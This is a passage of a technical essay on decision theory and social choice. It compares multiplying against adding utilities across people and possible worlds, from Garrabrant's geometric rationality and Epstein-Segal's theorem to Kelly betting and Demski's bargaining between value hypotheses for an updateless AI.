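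The reversal happens because the product depends on proportional changes in utility. Without the job, moving from Boston to Atlanta divides Bob's utility by 4 and multiplies Alice's by about 2.7, so the product falls. With an 80% chance of California, the same change takes Bob from 0.96 to 0.84, a loss of an eighth, and Alice from 0.30 to 0.40, a gain of a third, so the product rises. Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds 20%.

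If there is no job and the couple are willing to randomize, their best option under the rule is a lottery between the two cities, which they don't use in the story. A lottery with about a 37% chance of Atlanta and a 63% chance of Boston gives Bob an expected utility of 0.58 and Alice 0.48. The product is 0.28, compared with 0.24 for Boston. With an 80% chance of California, the best fallback is Atlanta for certain, because the chance of California already gives Bob the benefit he would have gotten from a coin toss between the cities.

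Garrabrant says the couple's preference for fairness is not local, because it depends on what happens in other possible worlds. Once the offer falls through, they carry out the plan they made beforehand, as an updateless agent would, rather than choosing as if California had never been a possibility. Garrabrant's reply to the objection that they could be exploited depends on this. A critic could also make their choices fit a single utility function by including the history of the job offer in the description of each outcome.

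One natural objection is that the couple could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice, which might leave them both better off than Atlanta would. Garrabrant accepts that if the two can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate and compensate whoever loses out. He uses a large, lasting decision as the example so that compensation would not obviously be possible. With one-for-one transfers, the reversal in the table disappears. Boston's total of 1.1 can be split into 0.55 each, for a product of 0.30, while Atlanta's 1.0 gives at most 0.25, and Boston remains the better fallback when California is a possibility. When utility can be transferred freely, adding and multiplying favour the same plan and differ only over how to divide the total. Compensation is harder between possible worlds than between spouses, because worlds can rarely transfer utility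 to each other unless a predictor like Omega arranges it.

One could also deny that a couple has preferences. On this view, compromising between Alice and Bob is a way to settle a dispute, and only rankings that satisfy the VNM axioms count as preferences. Garrabrant replies by asking whether Bob has preferences if the couple doesn't, and thinks it makes sense for one person to treat conflicting desires the way the couple treats its members. For an updateless agent, the disagreement is about more than the word "preferences", because the agent has to act on some ranking of policies.

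### Preferring a coin toss to either result

An agent that multiplies expected utilities can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, as in the earlier toss between A and B. Independence forbids this. The lists of utilities the agent ranks equally form a curve that bulges towards the origin, so the straight line between any two of them passes through lists the agent ranks higher.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave an example fourteen years before Garrabrant's essays. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. They can't merge in the way Dai had earlier suggested, which was to build a third AI whose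 utility function is a weighted sum of theirs and hand their resources over to it. With equal weights, the new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.95 if all the resources go to paperclips and 0.90 if they all go to staples. The linear agent makes paperclips, and the staple-maker gets nothing. A fair coin toss between the two projects gives the AIs expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.45. The product is 0.21 for the toss and 0 for either project on its own. A linear agent with weights of 0.90 for paperclips and 0.95 for staples would be indifferent between the two projects and the coin toss. But if the chance of success for staples were 0.91, it would put all the resources into staples.

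Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to be constrained by the standard theory of rationality. But the two AIs can hand over their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an agent that maximizes the winner's utility function. That agent satisfies every VNM axiom, so the AIs don't need to build a lasting agent that violates independence. As a group, however, they still violate it before the toss, because they prefer tossing the coin to either result, which no group that satisfies the VNM axioms does.

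The argument also assumes that both AIs know the chances of success before they merge. If neither knows which goal is easier, a linear merger can appeal to both, because their uncertainty gives each a chance of having its goal pursued, as the coin would. The coin can also be weighted. An AI that expects a 30% chance of winning a war should accept any merger that gives it a better chance than that, so an even split makes sense only if the two AIs are about equally strong.

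In Dai's second example, trying a combination on a locked safe costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and the safe's contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 2.7 units. If they merged into an agent whose probabilities were the average of theirs, it would give each guess a 45% chance, expect 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone, so they would refuse to merge. But this is no reason to multiply expected utilities, because a sum of the two AIs' own expectations also favours trying both guesses, 5.4 to 4, as does a product. The problem comes from averaging beliefs that the AIs don't share, as it did with the duel.

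Coin tosses raise another problem. If tossing a coin was better than making paperclips for certain, then when it comes up paperclips, there seems to be the same reason to toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that what might have happened still counts after the toss. They illustrate this with two people who share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health gives whoever gets it a utility of 10, while one unit of money gives 2 and two units give 3. Society maximizes the product of expected utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, for a product of 49.

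Now person 1 wins the toss. If society multiplied afresh, sticking to the plan would be worth 12 × 2 = 24 and giving the loser all the money would be worth 10 × 3 = 30, so society would abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal instead add what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. Sticking to the plan is then worth (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196 and giving the loser all the money is worth (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so society keeps the plan. When the job falls through, Alice and Bob make the same calculation, counting the life in California that Bob might have had, and they still move to Atlanta.

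Harsanyi had a different complaint about lotteries. He saw the accidents of birth as a lottery already, and doubted that a bureaucrat's lottery would be any fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that it needn't be. In their model, once genes have been assigned at random, there is nothing to gain from reshuffling them. They add that a utilitarian who is indifferent about who gets which genes must also be indifferent to the reshuffle, which seems worse. However, their answer depends on the point from which outcomes are evaluated, which they leave open. A society that starts evaluating after birth may still want a lottery. An updateless agent judges everything from the prior, so its starting point is fixed.

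Treating worlds as parts makes the preference for tossing a coin harder to defend. Suppose a prize is in the left-hand box in world 1 and in the right-hand box in world 2, the agent can open only one box, and its prior gives world 1 a probability of 0.9. Each world assigns a utility of 1 to the agent's opening the right box for that world, and 0 to a mistake. If the agent opens the left-hand box with probability t, then

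G = t^0.9 × (1 − t)^0.1,

which is highest at t = 0.9. So the agent wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it always opened the left-hand box, it would win with probability 0.9.

Garrabrant lists Thompson sampling, which means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, among the techniques of geometric rationality. The agent here does exactly this. It is often a good policy for someone who will face the same choice many times and can learn from the results. With a single choice and nothing to learn, it lowers the agent's chance of choosing the best option by eight percentage points. Spouses can have claims on each other that justify a sacrifice like this, but the case for making it for the sake of a possible world that is probably not actual is weaker.

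### Sharing in proportion to the weights

Geometric utilitarianism, a version of the rule developed in 2024, allows any set of positive weights. Suppose $100 has to be divided between Alice and Bob, and each values every dollar equally. A linear rule with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives Alice everything. The only alternative that a linear rule offers is complete indifference, if the weights happen to be equal. The geometric rule chooses Alice's share x to maximize

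x^0.7 × (100 − x)^0.3.

At the maximum, 0.7/x equals 0.3/(100 − x), so Alice gets $70 and Bob gets $30. The rule always divides the money in proportion to the weights. Similarly, if both want an indivisible good, such as the same hat, the geometric rule selects a lottery that Alice has a 70% chance of winning.

The linear rule is also more sensitive to small changes in the weights. If Alice's weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a linear agent takes all the money from her and gives it to Bob, while a geometric agent moves only $2. This makes geometric weights easier to negotiate. Two people about to build an agent to serve them both could agree on 0.51 and 0.49 under the geometric rule, but under the linear rule one of them would be agreeing to get nothing.

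Linear rules also divide money when each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. If Alice and Bob value money by its square root, a weighted sum with equal weights is maximized only by giving them $50 each. The linear rule goes to extremes only when the possible trade-offs form a straight line. A lottery between two outcomes always produces a straight line, because VNM utility is linear in probability, so the linear rule still has this problem with the hat.

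Any positive point on a smooth frontier of Pareto-optimal lists can be the geometric rule's choice, given suitable weights. Suppose the point is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and that x maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights a₁, …, aₙ. The geometric weights that also select x are

wᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ).

This follows from the logarithm of G, which rises at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ as xᵢ increases. For x to maximize G on the frontier, these rates must be proportional to a₁, …, aₙ, which describe the frontier's slope at x. So wᵢ must be proportional to aᵢxᵢ. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1, so part i's geometric weight is its share of the weighted sum.

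In the two menus used earlier to distinguish Harsanyi's theorem from the supporting hyperplane theorem, the products are largest at (5, 5) and (10, 5). The formula gives geometric weights of ½ and ½ at both points, although the linear weights are 1 and 1 for the first menu and 1 and 2 for the second. If an agent had instead chosen (16, 2) from the second menu, its weighted total would be 16 + 2 × 2 = 20, and its geometric weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

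The formula finds weights that fit a choice someone has already made, as the supporting hyperplane theorem does, and such weights exist for almost any sensible choice. It is therefore not a geometric counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. An agent has a geometric rule only if the same weights fit its choices from every menu.

### Which axioms lead to a product?

Harsanyi derived addition from conditions that don't mention addition. To do the same for multiplication, one needs something to put in place of independence.

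In a follow-up post, *concave utility question*, Garrabrant proposes two weaker conditions to replace independence. One is that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. The other is that if A is better than B, any mixture of A and B is better than B. Both follow from independence, and every geometric mean of expected utilities satisfies them.

Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, the first condition guarantees a utility function on lotteries that is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its two lotteries. Garrabrant wanted a concave function, one whose value for a mixture is at least the average of its values for the two lotteries. A geometric mean of expected utilities is always concave. But the post gives a counterexample in which both conditions hold and no concave function represents the ranking. As the probability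 of one outcome rises, the value of the lottery rises, levels off for an instant, rises to a peak and then falls. Relabelling the values to remove the level spot on the way up creates a new problem at the same height on the way down. Garrabrant came to doubt that any neat theorem would establish concavity, which is itself a much weaker condition than being a product of expected utilities.

Epstein and Segal did obtain a specific formula. They start from Diamond's example of a good that only one of two equally deserving people can have. Each person's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, while society's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy Strong Pareto. In place of independence they put two conditions:

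- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between a lottery with chance α of p and 1 − α of q and one with chance 1 − α of p and α of q.
- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between p and q, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, then a fair coin toss between p and q is strictly better than either.

They defend mixture symmetry by arguing that if society is indifferent between p and q, the competing claims balance. Preferring a 70% chance of p and a 30% chance of q to the reverse would favour the people who want p, which contradicts that judgement. They apply the condition only to lotteries, where just one outcome occurs, and not to bundles of goods. Someone who likes a bottle of wine exactly as much as a steak has no reason to be indifferent between two thirds of the bottle with a third of the steak and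 the reverse.

Randomization preference is the condition that rules out independence, and it also rules out some weaker substitutes. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a family of theories that require only betweenness, the condition that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, any mixture of them is equally good. Someone who prefers the coin toss in Diamond's example violates betweenness too.

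Epstein and Segal prove that society satisfies all these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities,

W(u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave over the available lists. Strictly quasi-concave means here that the midpoint between two different but equally good lists is better than either. It is easy to check that a quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. Along the straight line between two lists, its graph is a parabola, and a parabola with equal heights at both ends is symmetric about the middle. The harder part of the proof is that nothing else satisfies the conditions, apart from functions that give the same ranking as a quadratic one.

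For two equally weighted parts, G is the square root of u₁u₂, so it gives the same ranking as u₁u₂, which is quadratic. This product meets every condition of the theorem as long as both utilities stay positive, and Epstein and Segal use it in the example about health and money.

With three equally weighted parts, ranking by the product u₁u₂u₃ violates mixture symmetry. The lists (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8, so a lottery with a 25% chance of the first and a 75% chance of the second should be as good as one with the chances swapped. But the first lottery gives expected utilities of (1.75, 1.75, 3.5), with a product of 10.72, and the second gives (1.25, 1.25, 6.5), with a product of 10.16. Multiplying also violates mixture symmetry when two parts have unequal weights. If the first part has twice the weight of the second, the whole ranks lists by u₁²u₂, and (1, 4) and (2,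 1) are equally good at 4. A 25% chance of the first list and a 75% chance of the second is worth 5.36, but the reverse is worth 5.08. So Epstein and Segal's theorem supports multiplying only for two equally weighted parts, which excludes an updateless agent whose prior covers more than two worlds or weights two worlds unequally.

If the parts count equally, the theorem allows other functions for any number of them. Epstein and Segal's main example is

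W(u) = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σ uᵢuⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different parts and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. As λ approaches 1, this approaches the square of the sum of utilities, which ranks lists exactly as the sum does. For two parts, λ = 0 gives twice the product. The parameter therefore leads from Garrabrant's rule to Harsanyi's by degrees, and Alice and Bob don't have to go all the way to the product. With the utilities in the table, they prefer Boston to Atlanta whatever λ is, and they choose Atlanta as the fallback from California as long as λ is below about 0.66.

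With three worlds, λ = 0 no longer gives a product. It gives twice the sum of the pairwise products, u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃, which can be positive even when one world gets zero utility. For example, a policy that gives the worlds utilities of (0, 6, 6) has a higher sum of pairwise products than one that gives them (3, 3, 3), 36 against 27, but a lower product of all three, 0 against 27. An agent can therefore care about fairness between worlds, and toss coins for its sake, without letting one world's very low utility outweigh all the others.

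The three-way product has an advantage over the sum of pairwise products. If one part's utilities are all multiplied by 10, every three-way product is multiplied by 10 and the ranking stays the same. In the sum of pairwise products, only the terms that include that part grow, so the ranking can change. Someone who wants to multiply across many worlds can therefore defend doing so by arguing that the worlds' utilities have no common unit. Nash assumed this about his bargainers, but the argument is harder to make for an agent that values a dollar equally in every world.

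## Averaging the product: giving up unanimity

Alice and Bob averaged each person's utility over the possible futures and then multiplied the two averages. They could instead multiply their utilities within each future and then average the products. With the same illustrative numbers, the product is 0.16 in Atlanta, 0.24 in Boston and 0.30 in California. An 80% chance of California then scores 0.272 with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.288 with Boston. Boston scores higher than Atlanta whether or not California is possible, so the couple satisfies independence again, but gives up ex ante Pareto.

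### Multiplying inside each outcome

Let uᵢ be part i's utility in a single outcome, and let E stand for the expectation over outcomes. The expected product is

E[u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ].

With weights as exponents, summing to 1, it becomes the expected geometric mean,

E[u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ],

and with logarithms in place of powers it becomes the expected sum of logarithms,

E[w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + … + wₙ log uₙ].

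If all utilities are positive, each rule assigns a number to every outcome and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. This assignment is a VNM utility function for the whole, so the whole satisfies all four axioms. With equal weights, the three rules rank sure outcomes identically and differ only over lotteries. But none of these functions is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem each rule must violate Pareto for some pair of lotteries.

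Mongin and Pivato (2018) contrast ex ante Pareto with an ex post version, which applies once uncertainty is resolved. Rules that multiply utilities and then average the products respect agreement about final outcomes, because an outcome that is better for every part has a larger product, but they can override agreement about lotteries.

Suppose a fair coin decides between the payoffs (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and the alternative is (0.5, 0.5) for certain. Each part expects 0.55 from the coin, so both prefer it to the certain 0.5. The product is 0.1 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 0.25 for the certain payoffs. The sum of natural logarithms is −2.30 for the coin and −1.39 for the certain payoffs. Maximizing the expected value of either quantity therefore selects the certain payoffs, even though both parts prefer the coin.

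The product of expected utilities ranks the coin above (0.5, 0.5), as the parts do, by 0.3025 to 0.25. But an agent using it prefers the coin while knowing that either result would be worse than (0.5, 0.5) if judged as a sure outcome. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives a larger example, in which climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under a rule based only on expected utilities.

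Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) argue in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between irrationality and paternalism. A sum avoids this choice because adding utilities before averaging gives the same result as adding them afterward. Myerson (1981) shows in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that only utilitarian rules satisfy both a linearity condition and Pareto optimality.

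### Agreement among people who don't know who will lose

Fleurbaey argues that the parts' agreement in cases like the coin toss deserves little weight. Ann and Bob may both like a gamble, but one of them is certain to lose from it and would reject it if fully informed. Economists normally let informed preferences override ignorant ones, so he thinks they should do the same here.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives the fullest version of the argument. Teresa, a stranger, can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, two children who will otherwise go blind. The first would leave both children with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second would give one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leave the other severely impaired (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. Each child's expected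 utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about that child would choose it.

Suppose Teresa knew that Bill would be the loser. She couldn't justify the riskier medicine to him by saying his guardian, who didn't know this, had liked the odds. If she could easily find out who would lose, she ought to. In the actual case she can't, but she doesn't need to. By assumption, she thinks helping the worse-off child outweighs the lower total, so she would choose the safer medicine whichever child was going to lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that if you would rank two options the same way whatever the full facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.

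Multiplying leads to a different choice in this example. The product is 1 × 0.65 = 0.65 for the riskier medicine and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the safer one, so all three rules that multiply first choose the riskier medicine, as the guardians do. The argument supports judging lotteries by their final outcomes, but it doesn't show that the product is the right way to judge those outcomes.

The obvious objection is that this overrides every part's own attitude to risk. A VNM utility function already reflects how a person weighs a chance of 1 against a chance of 0.65. The two men in the duel discussed earlier agreed only because their beliefs were incompatible, but Adam's and Bill's guardians agree about the odds and are right about them.

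Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider what would change if Adam and Bill were adults who asked for the riskier medicine. They doubt that respect for autonomy requires following poorly informed preferences. They also point out that the medicine is Teresa's, and that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make. But they allow that someone Adam and Bill had appointed to act for them might have good reason to do what both wanted. An agent that exists to serve its parts looks more like that appointee than like Teresa.

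### Risks that everyone shares

The argument from full information doesn't apply when everyone wins or loses together. If the riskier medicine either gave both children perfect sight or left both severely impaired, Teresa could not say in advance which medicine she would choose with full information, so she would not have this reason to override the guardians.

Fleurbaey uses this to narrow down the acceptable rules. Suppose the whole never prefers an option whose result is certain to be worse, and follows the parts both when there is no risk and when they all share the same risk. It must then rank lotteries by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, which is the utility level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every part had it. If the whole ranks sure outcomes by the product of the parts' utilities, the equivalent of (1, 0.1) is their geometric mean,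 about 0.316. So of the rules that multiply first, only the expected geometric mean meets Fleurbaey's conditions.

In the first three rows below, each part has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1. The rows differ only in whether the two parts always get 1 together, get it independently, or never get it together.

| Lottery | Product of expected utilities | Expected product | Expected geometric mean | Expected sum of logs |
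| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win together | 0.3025 | 0.505 | 0.55 | −2.30 |
| Win independently | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.433 | −2.30 |
| Only one wins | 0.3025 | 0.1 | 0.316 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 each for certain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.39 |

Both parts prefer all three gambles to certainty, but the expected sum of logarithms ranks all three below certainty, including the one in which the parts can only win or lose together. Concern about inequality cannot explain the low ranking of that gamble, since the parts always end up equal. The expected product ranks it above certainty, but can also favour shared risks that neither part wants. If certainty gave each part 0.6 instead of 0.5, both would prefer it to the gamble's expected 0.55, yet the expected product would be higher for the gamble (0.505) than for certainty (0.36).

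The expected geometric mean agrees with the parts' preferences whenever they share a risk equally, but it can go against them when only one part takes a risk. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 0.5 for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 0.1, and Bob gets b either way. With equal weights, the coin toss is worth 0.658 × √b and certainty is worth 0.707 × √b. The whole therefore chooses certainty, even though Ann prefers the coin toss, which gives her an expected utility of 0.55, and Bob is indifferent.

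Fleurbaey proves that this problem is general. If the whole must follow the preferences of any group that shares an equal risk while everyone else faces none, and must also meet the condition about results that are certain to be worse, then it must again use a weighted sum of utilities. He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general, but replies that it can be sensible to worry that people who take a risk might end up worse off than those who don't. That reply doesn't justify multiplying utilities. √b appears on both sides of the comparison, so the whole is just as cautious when Ann would remain far better off than Bob whatever happened.

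Its caution depends instead on Ann's weight. The whole is indifferent between Ann's coin toss and a sure utility for her of 0.55 if she has all the weight, 0.43 if she has half and 0.32 if she has 1%. If the parts are possible worlds and the weights are their prior probabilities, the agent would be more cautious on behalf of improbable worlds than probable ones, though nothing in the worlds' own rankings justifies the difference.

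### When the only lottery is the agent's own coin

Suppose an updateless agent scores each deterministic policy by the product of its utilities across worlds, and scores a randomized policy by averaging the scores of the deterministic policies it might draw. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the agent never has a reason to randomize.

This removes the loss from Thompson sampling in the problem of the two boxes, where the prior gives the left-hand box a 90% chance of holding the prize. Suppose a mistake has a utility of 0.1 rather than 0, so that every product is positive. The geometric mean is 0.79 for always opening the left-hand box and 0.13 for always opening the right-hand one, so the agent opens the left-hand box and wins with probability 0.9. If a mistake has a utility of 0, every deterministic policy has a product of 0, and the agent is indifferent between opening either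 box and tossing any coin to choose between them.

Can Fleurbaey's argument justify overriding what all the worlds prefer? *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) gives an earlier version, which compares a coin toss with a device that already has the winner's name on it in writing nobody can read. An impartial judge who doesn't care which name it is should treat the two alike, and should treat a truly random device the same way. The agent's coin fits this description, since once it lands, the policy is fixed and one of the worlds has lost.

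But the argument's moral force depends on the certainty that someone will lose. Adam and Bill are both real, and one of them will live with a severe impairment. If two worlds are incompatible alternatives, at most one is actual, and nobody experiences a poor result in the other. Full information would also tell the agent which world is actual, so only one part would matter. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves say that their argument implies nothing about risks to a single person.

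An agent that relies on this argument therefore needs a reason to discount agreement that depends on not knowing how its coin will land, when all its weights depend on not knowing which world is actual. It can answer that an updateless agent deliberately keeps to its prior, but that only explains why it keeps the weights, not why it should reject a policy that every world prefers.

The correlations in the table are another difficulty. Among people, it makes sense to care whether they win together. Fleurbaey compares hazards with the same expected number of deaths and concludes that one certain to kill exactly one of two people is worse than one that kills both or neither. An updateless agent could also plan to use a coin the same way in both worlds or in opposite ways. If only one world is actual, only one of the tosses happens. Unless a predictor compares the two plans, nothing in either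 world depends on the difference, but the expected product is 0.505 if the coin is used the same way and 0.1 if it is used in opposite ways. The expected sum of logarithms avoids this, but it also rejects even the risks that all the worlds would accept together.

### Kelly betting and long-run growth

All these distinctions disappear if each world has a single certain payoff. The geometric mean over worlds is then a geometric mean over outcomes, and an agent that maximizes it is a Kelly bettor, who maximizes expected utility with a logarithmic utility function.

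Suppose a bet on a fair coin gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails. Staking all of one's wealth gains 5% per toss on average, but a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss. If one stakes a quarter of one's wealth on each toss, a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6% per toss. A quarter is the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Garrabrant accepts that a bettor who chooses stakes this way can be seen as VNM-rational.

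Kelly betting and Garrabrant's rule give different values when there is a lottery inside each world. Suppose a policy leads in every world to a coin toss for $1 or $4, and utility is linear in dollars. Garrabrant's rule multiplies the worlds' expected utilities, so it averages within each world first and gives the policy a value of $2.50. The Kelly bettor values it at $2, the geometric mean of $1 and $4. Only the Kelly bettor would take a sure $2.20 instead of the policy. So the success of Kelly betting is not evidence for giving up independence.

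*On The Independence Axiom* argues that maximizing long-run growth does violate independence. The essay draws on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, which derives the function to maximize from how wealth evolves. If gains and losses multiply wealth, the function is logarithmic, and if they add fixed amounts, it is linear. One commenter objected that the agent always maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, and that different circumstances merely call for different bets. The author, Ihor, replied that an agent following ergodicity economics and one with logarithmic utility do choose differently. For example, if each has $100 in an additive setting and is offered a coin toss that adds $60 or subtracts $50, the first accepts because the average gain is $5, while the second refuses because 160 × 50 is less than 100 × 100.

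Ihor is right that the choices differ, though the commenter could answer that two losses in a row would leave the first agent with nothing, which is a strange way to pursue growth. But a difference from logarithmic utility doesn't by itself violate independence. To show a violation, Ihor offers two lotteries that share a component C, and says that the preference between the remaining components, A and B, can reverse depending on whether C is a multiplicative or an additive process. In the independence axiom, however, C is what happens instead of A or B, so C has no effect on how wealth grows if A happens. A theory could still evaluate A differently because of C, which would violate independence, but the growth rate of wealth under A is no reason to do so.

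Ihor also says that the agent's preferences depend on the process that produces final wealth as well as on its distribution. If so, two processes with the same distribution of final wealth can count as different outcomes, and preferring one to the other doesn't by itself violate independence. Another commenter thought the theory violated completeness instead, since no single function handles both additive and multiplicative gambles.

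Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, complains that work in ergodicity economics often presents expected utility as applying only to one-off decisions. Expected utility can also evaluate a whole sequence of bets by the final wealth it produces. The VNM axioms also don't require anyone to care about long-run growth. One of Ihor's readers pointed out that someone who has $1, urgently needs $2 and has no other way to get it may sensibly stake everything on the coin that shrinks wealth in the long run.

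## Bargaining between hypotheses: giving up fixed weights

The rules so far depart from Harsanyi by combining the parts' utilities by some method other than addition, but their weights stay the same from one decision to the next. In Demski's proposal in *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory), the weights can change. The agent picks a policy by multiplying utilities, and Demski then describes that policy as the choice of an ordinary expected utility maximizer with an adjusted prior. The adjusted prior results from a bargain between hypotheses, so a different bargain can yield different weights.

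### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's problem concerns value learning, the idea that a very capable AI should learn what humans want by observing them, because nobody can write it all down beforehand. Learning seems to mean updating on evidence, which an updateless agent never does.

Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. If they value rainbows ("rainbow-world"), a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies ("puppy-world"), puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The AI can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up. Making whatever the local humans value has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected utility of only 50. So an updateless agent behaves like a learner here, because its best policy uses the observation.

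In the second version, the utility function under each hypothesis about human values counts both worlds equally. If humans value rainbows, they also want rainbows in the world where humans would have valued puppies, and likewise if they value puppies. Rainbows in both worlds are now worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true.

| Policy | First version: expected utility | Second version: utility if rainbows are right | Second version: utility if puppies are right | Second version: expected utility |
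| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| What local humans value | 95 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The reverse | 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless agent now makes rainbows everywhere. In puppy-world it can see that humans want puppies, and it fills their universe with rainbows anyway.

Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbors", a term from the researcher Diffractor. The value of puppy-world can depend on rainbow-world, even though only one of them is actual, because a world can contain facts about what would have happened in another. For example, someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. The Game of Life is a mathematical system of cells that switch on and off, and anyone who cares about its patterns whether or not a computer ever runs them already has nosy values. Even someone who cares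 only about local puppies has a stake in both worlds if they believe that Omega creates puppies in puppy-world depending on what the AI would do in rainbow-world.

The agent could rule out nosy hypotheses by giving them a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. One reader suggested giving the AI a preference for matching the values it observes locally. This restores value learning, but the AI would then ignore whatever humans care about elsewhere. Another reader disliked Demski's name for the hypotheses that aren't nosy, "nice neighbors", since under them it doesn't matter if everyone elsewhere is being tortured.

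### The default and the product of gains

Demski's solution is to have the hypotheses bargain:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, …, Hₙ.
2. Take as the disagreement point the policy π₀ that an agent that updates would follow.
3. Choose the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses, of the gains E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π₀).

Here E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. An agent that updates gives a hypothesis more influence over its actions as the evidence for that hypothesis grows, so step 2 guarantees that expected utility under the correct hypothesis is at least roughly what an AI that learns would achieve. Step 3 looks for trades between hypotheses that improve on this under every hypothesis.

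A second version of the rule raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of its prior probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had used this formula for a person torn between moral theories, with the person's credence in each theory as the exponent. They point out that splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies share the theory's credence and xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. Without exponents, the theory would be counted twice.

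One of Demski's readers pointed out that if two hypotheses both lose, the formulas multiply their negative gains to a positive number, so the agent could choose a policy that is worse for both. The agent therefore has to restrict itself to policies from which no hypothesis loses. The reader also worried that the exponents favour improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, but this is mistaken. Multiplying all of a hypothesis's gains by 1,000 multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't depend on whether the gains are above or below 1.

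Bargaining changes nothing in the second version of the puppies problem, because the disagreement point is already Pareto-optimal. That point is what the agent gets by updating: (100, 90), with the rainbow hypothesis's utility listed first. It lies exactly halfway between (200, 0), from always making rainbows, and (0, 180), from always making puppies. Any other policy, including a randomized one, is worse for one of the hypotheses or leaves both utilities unchanged.

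The puppy hypothesis still gets 90, but only because the default gives it 90. An agent that skipped step 3 would do equally well. The reverse policy, which gives puppies to humans who want rainbows and rainbows to humans who want puppies, also yields (100, 90), so the rule ranks value learning and its opposite equally.

### A bargain with something to trade

The following example changes Demski's numbers so that trade is worthwhile. Both hypotheses are still nosy, and the agent can divide each world between rainbows and puppies in any proportion.

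| | Value to the rainbow hypothesis if filled with rainbows | Value to the puppy hypothesis if filled with puppies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rainbow-world | 100 | 90 |
| Puppy-world | 100 | 40 |

An agent that updates makes rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world, for (100, 40). This wastes an opportunity, because rainbow-world is the better place for puppies and the two worlds are equally good for rainbows. Swapping them gives (100, 90). From there, each additional unit for the rainbow hypothesis costs the puppy hypothesis 0.9. If the rainbow hypothesis gains x over the default, the puppy hypothesis gains 50 − 0.9x, and the product

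x × (50 − 0.9x)

is largest when x is about 27.8. The bargain therefore gives about (127.8, 65). An agent that maximized expected utility with its honest prior of one half each would instead make rainbows everywhere, for (200, 0).

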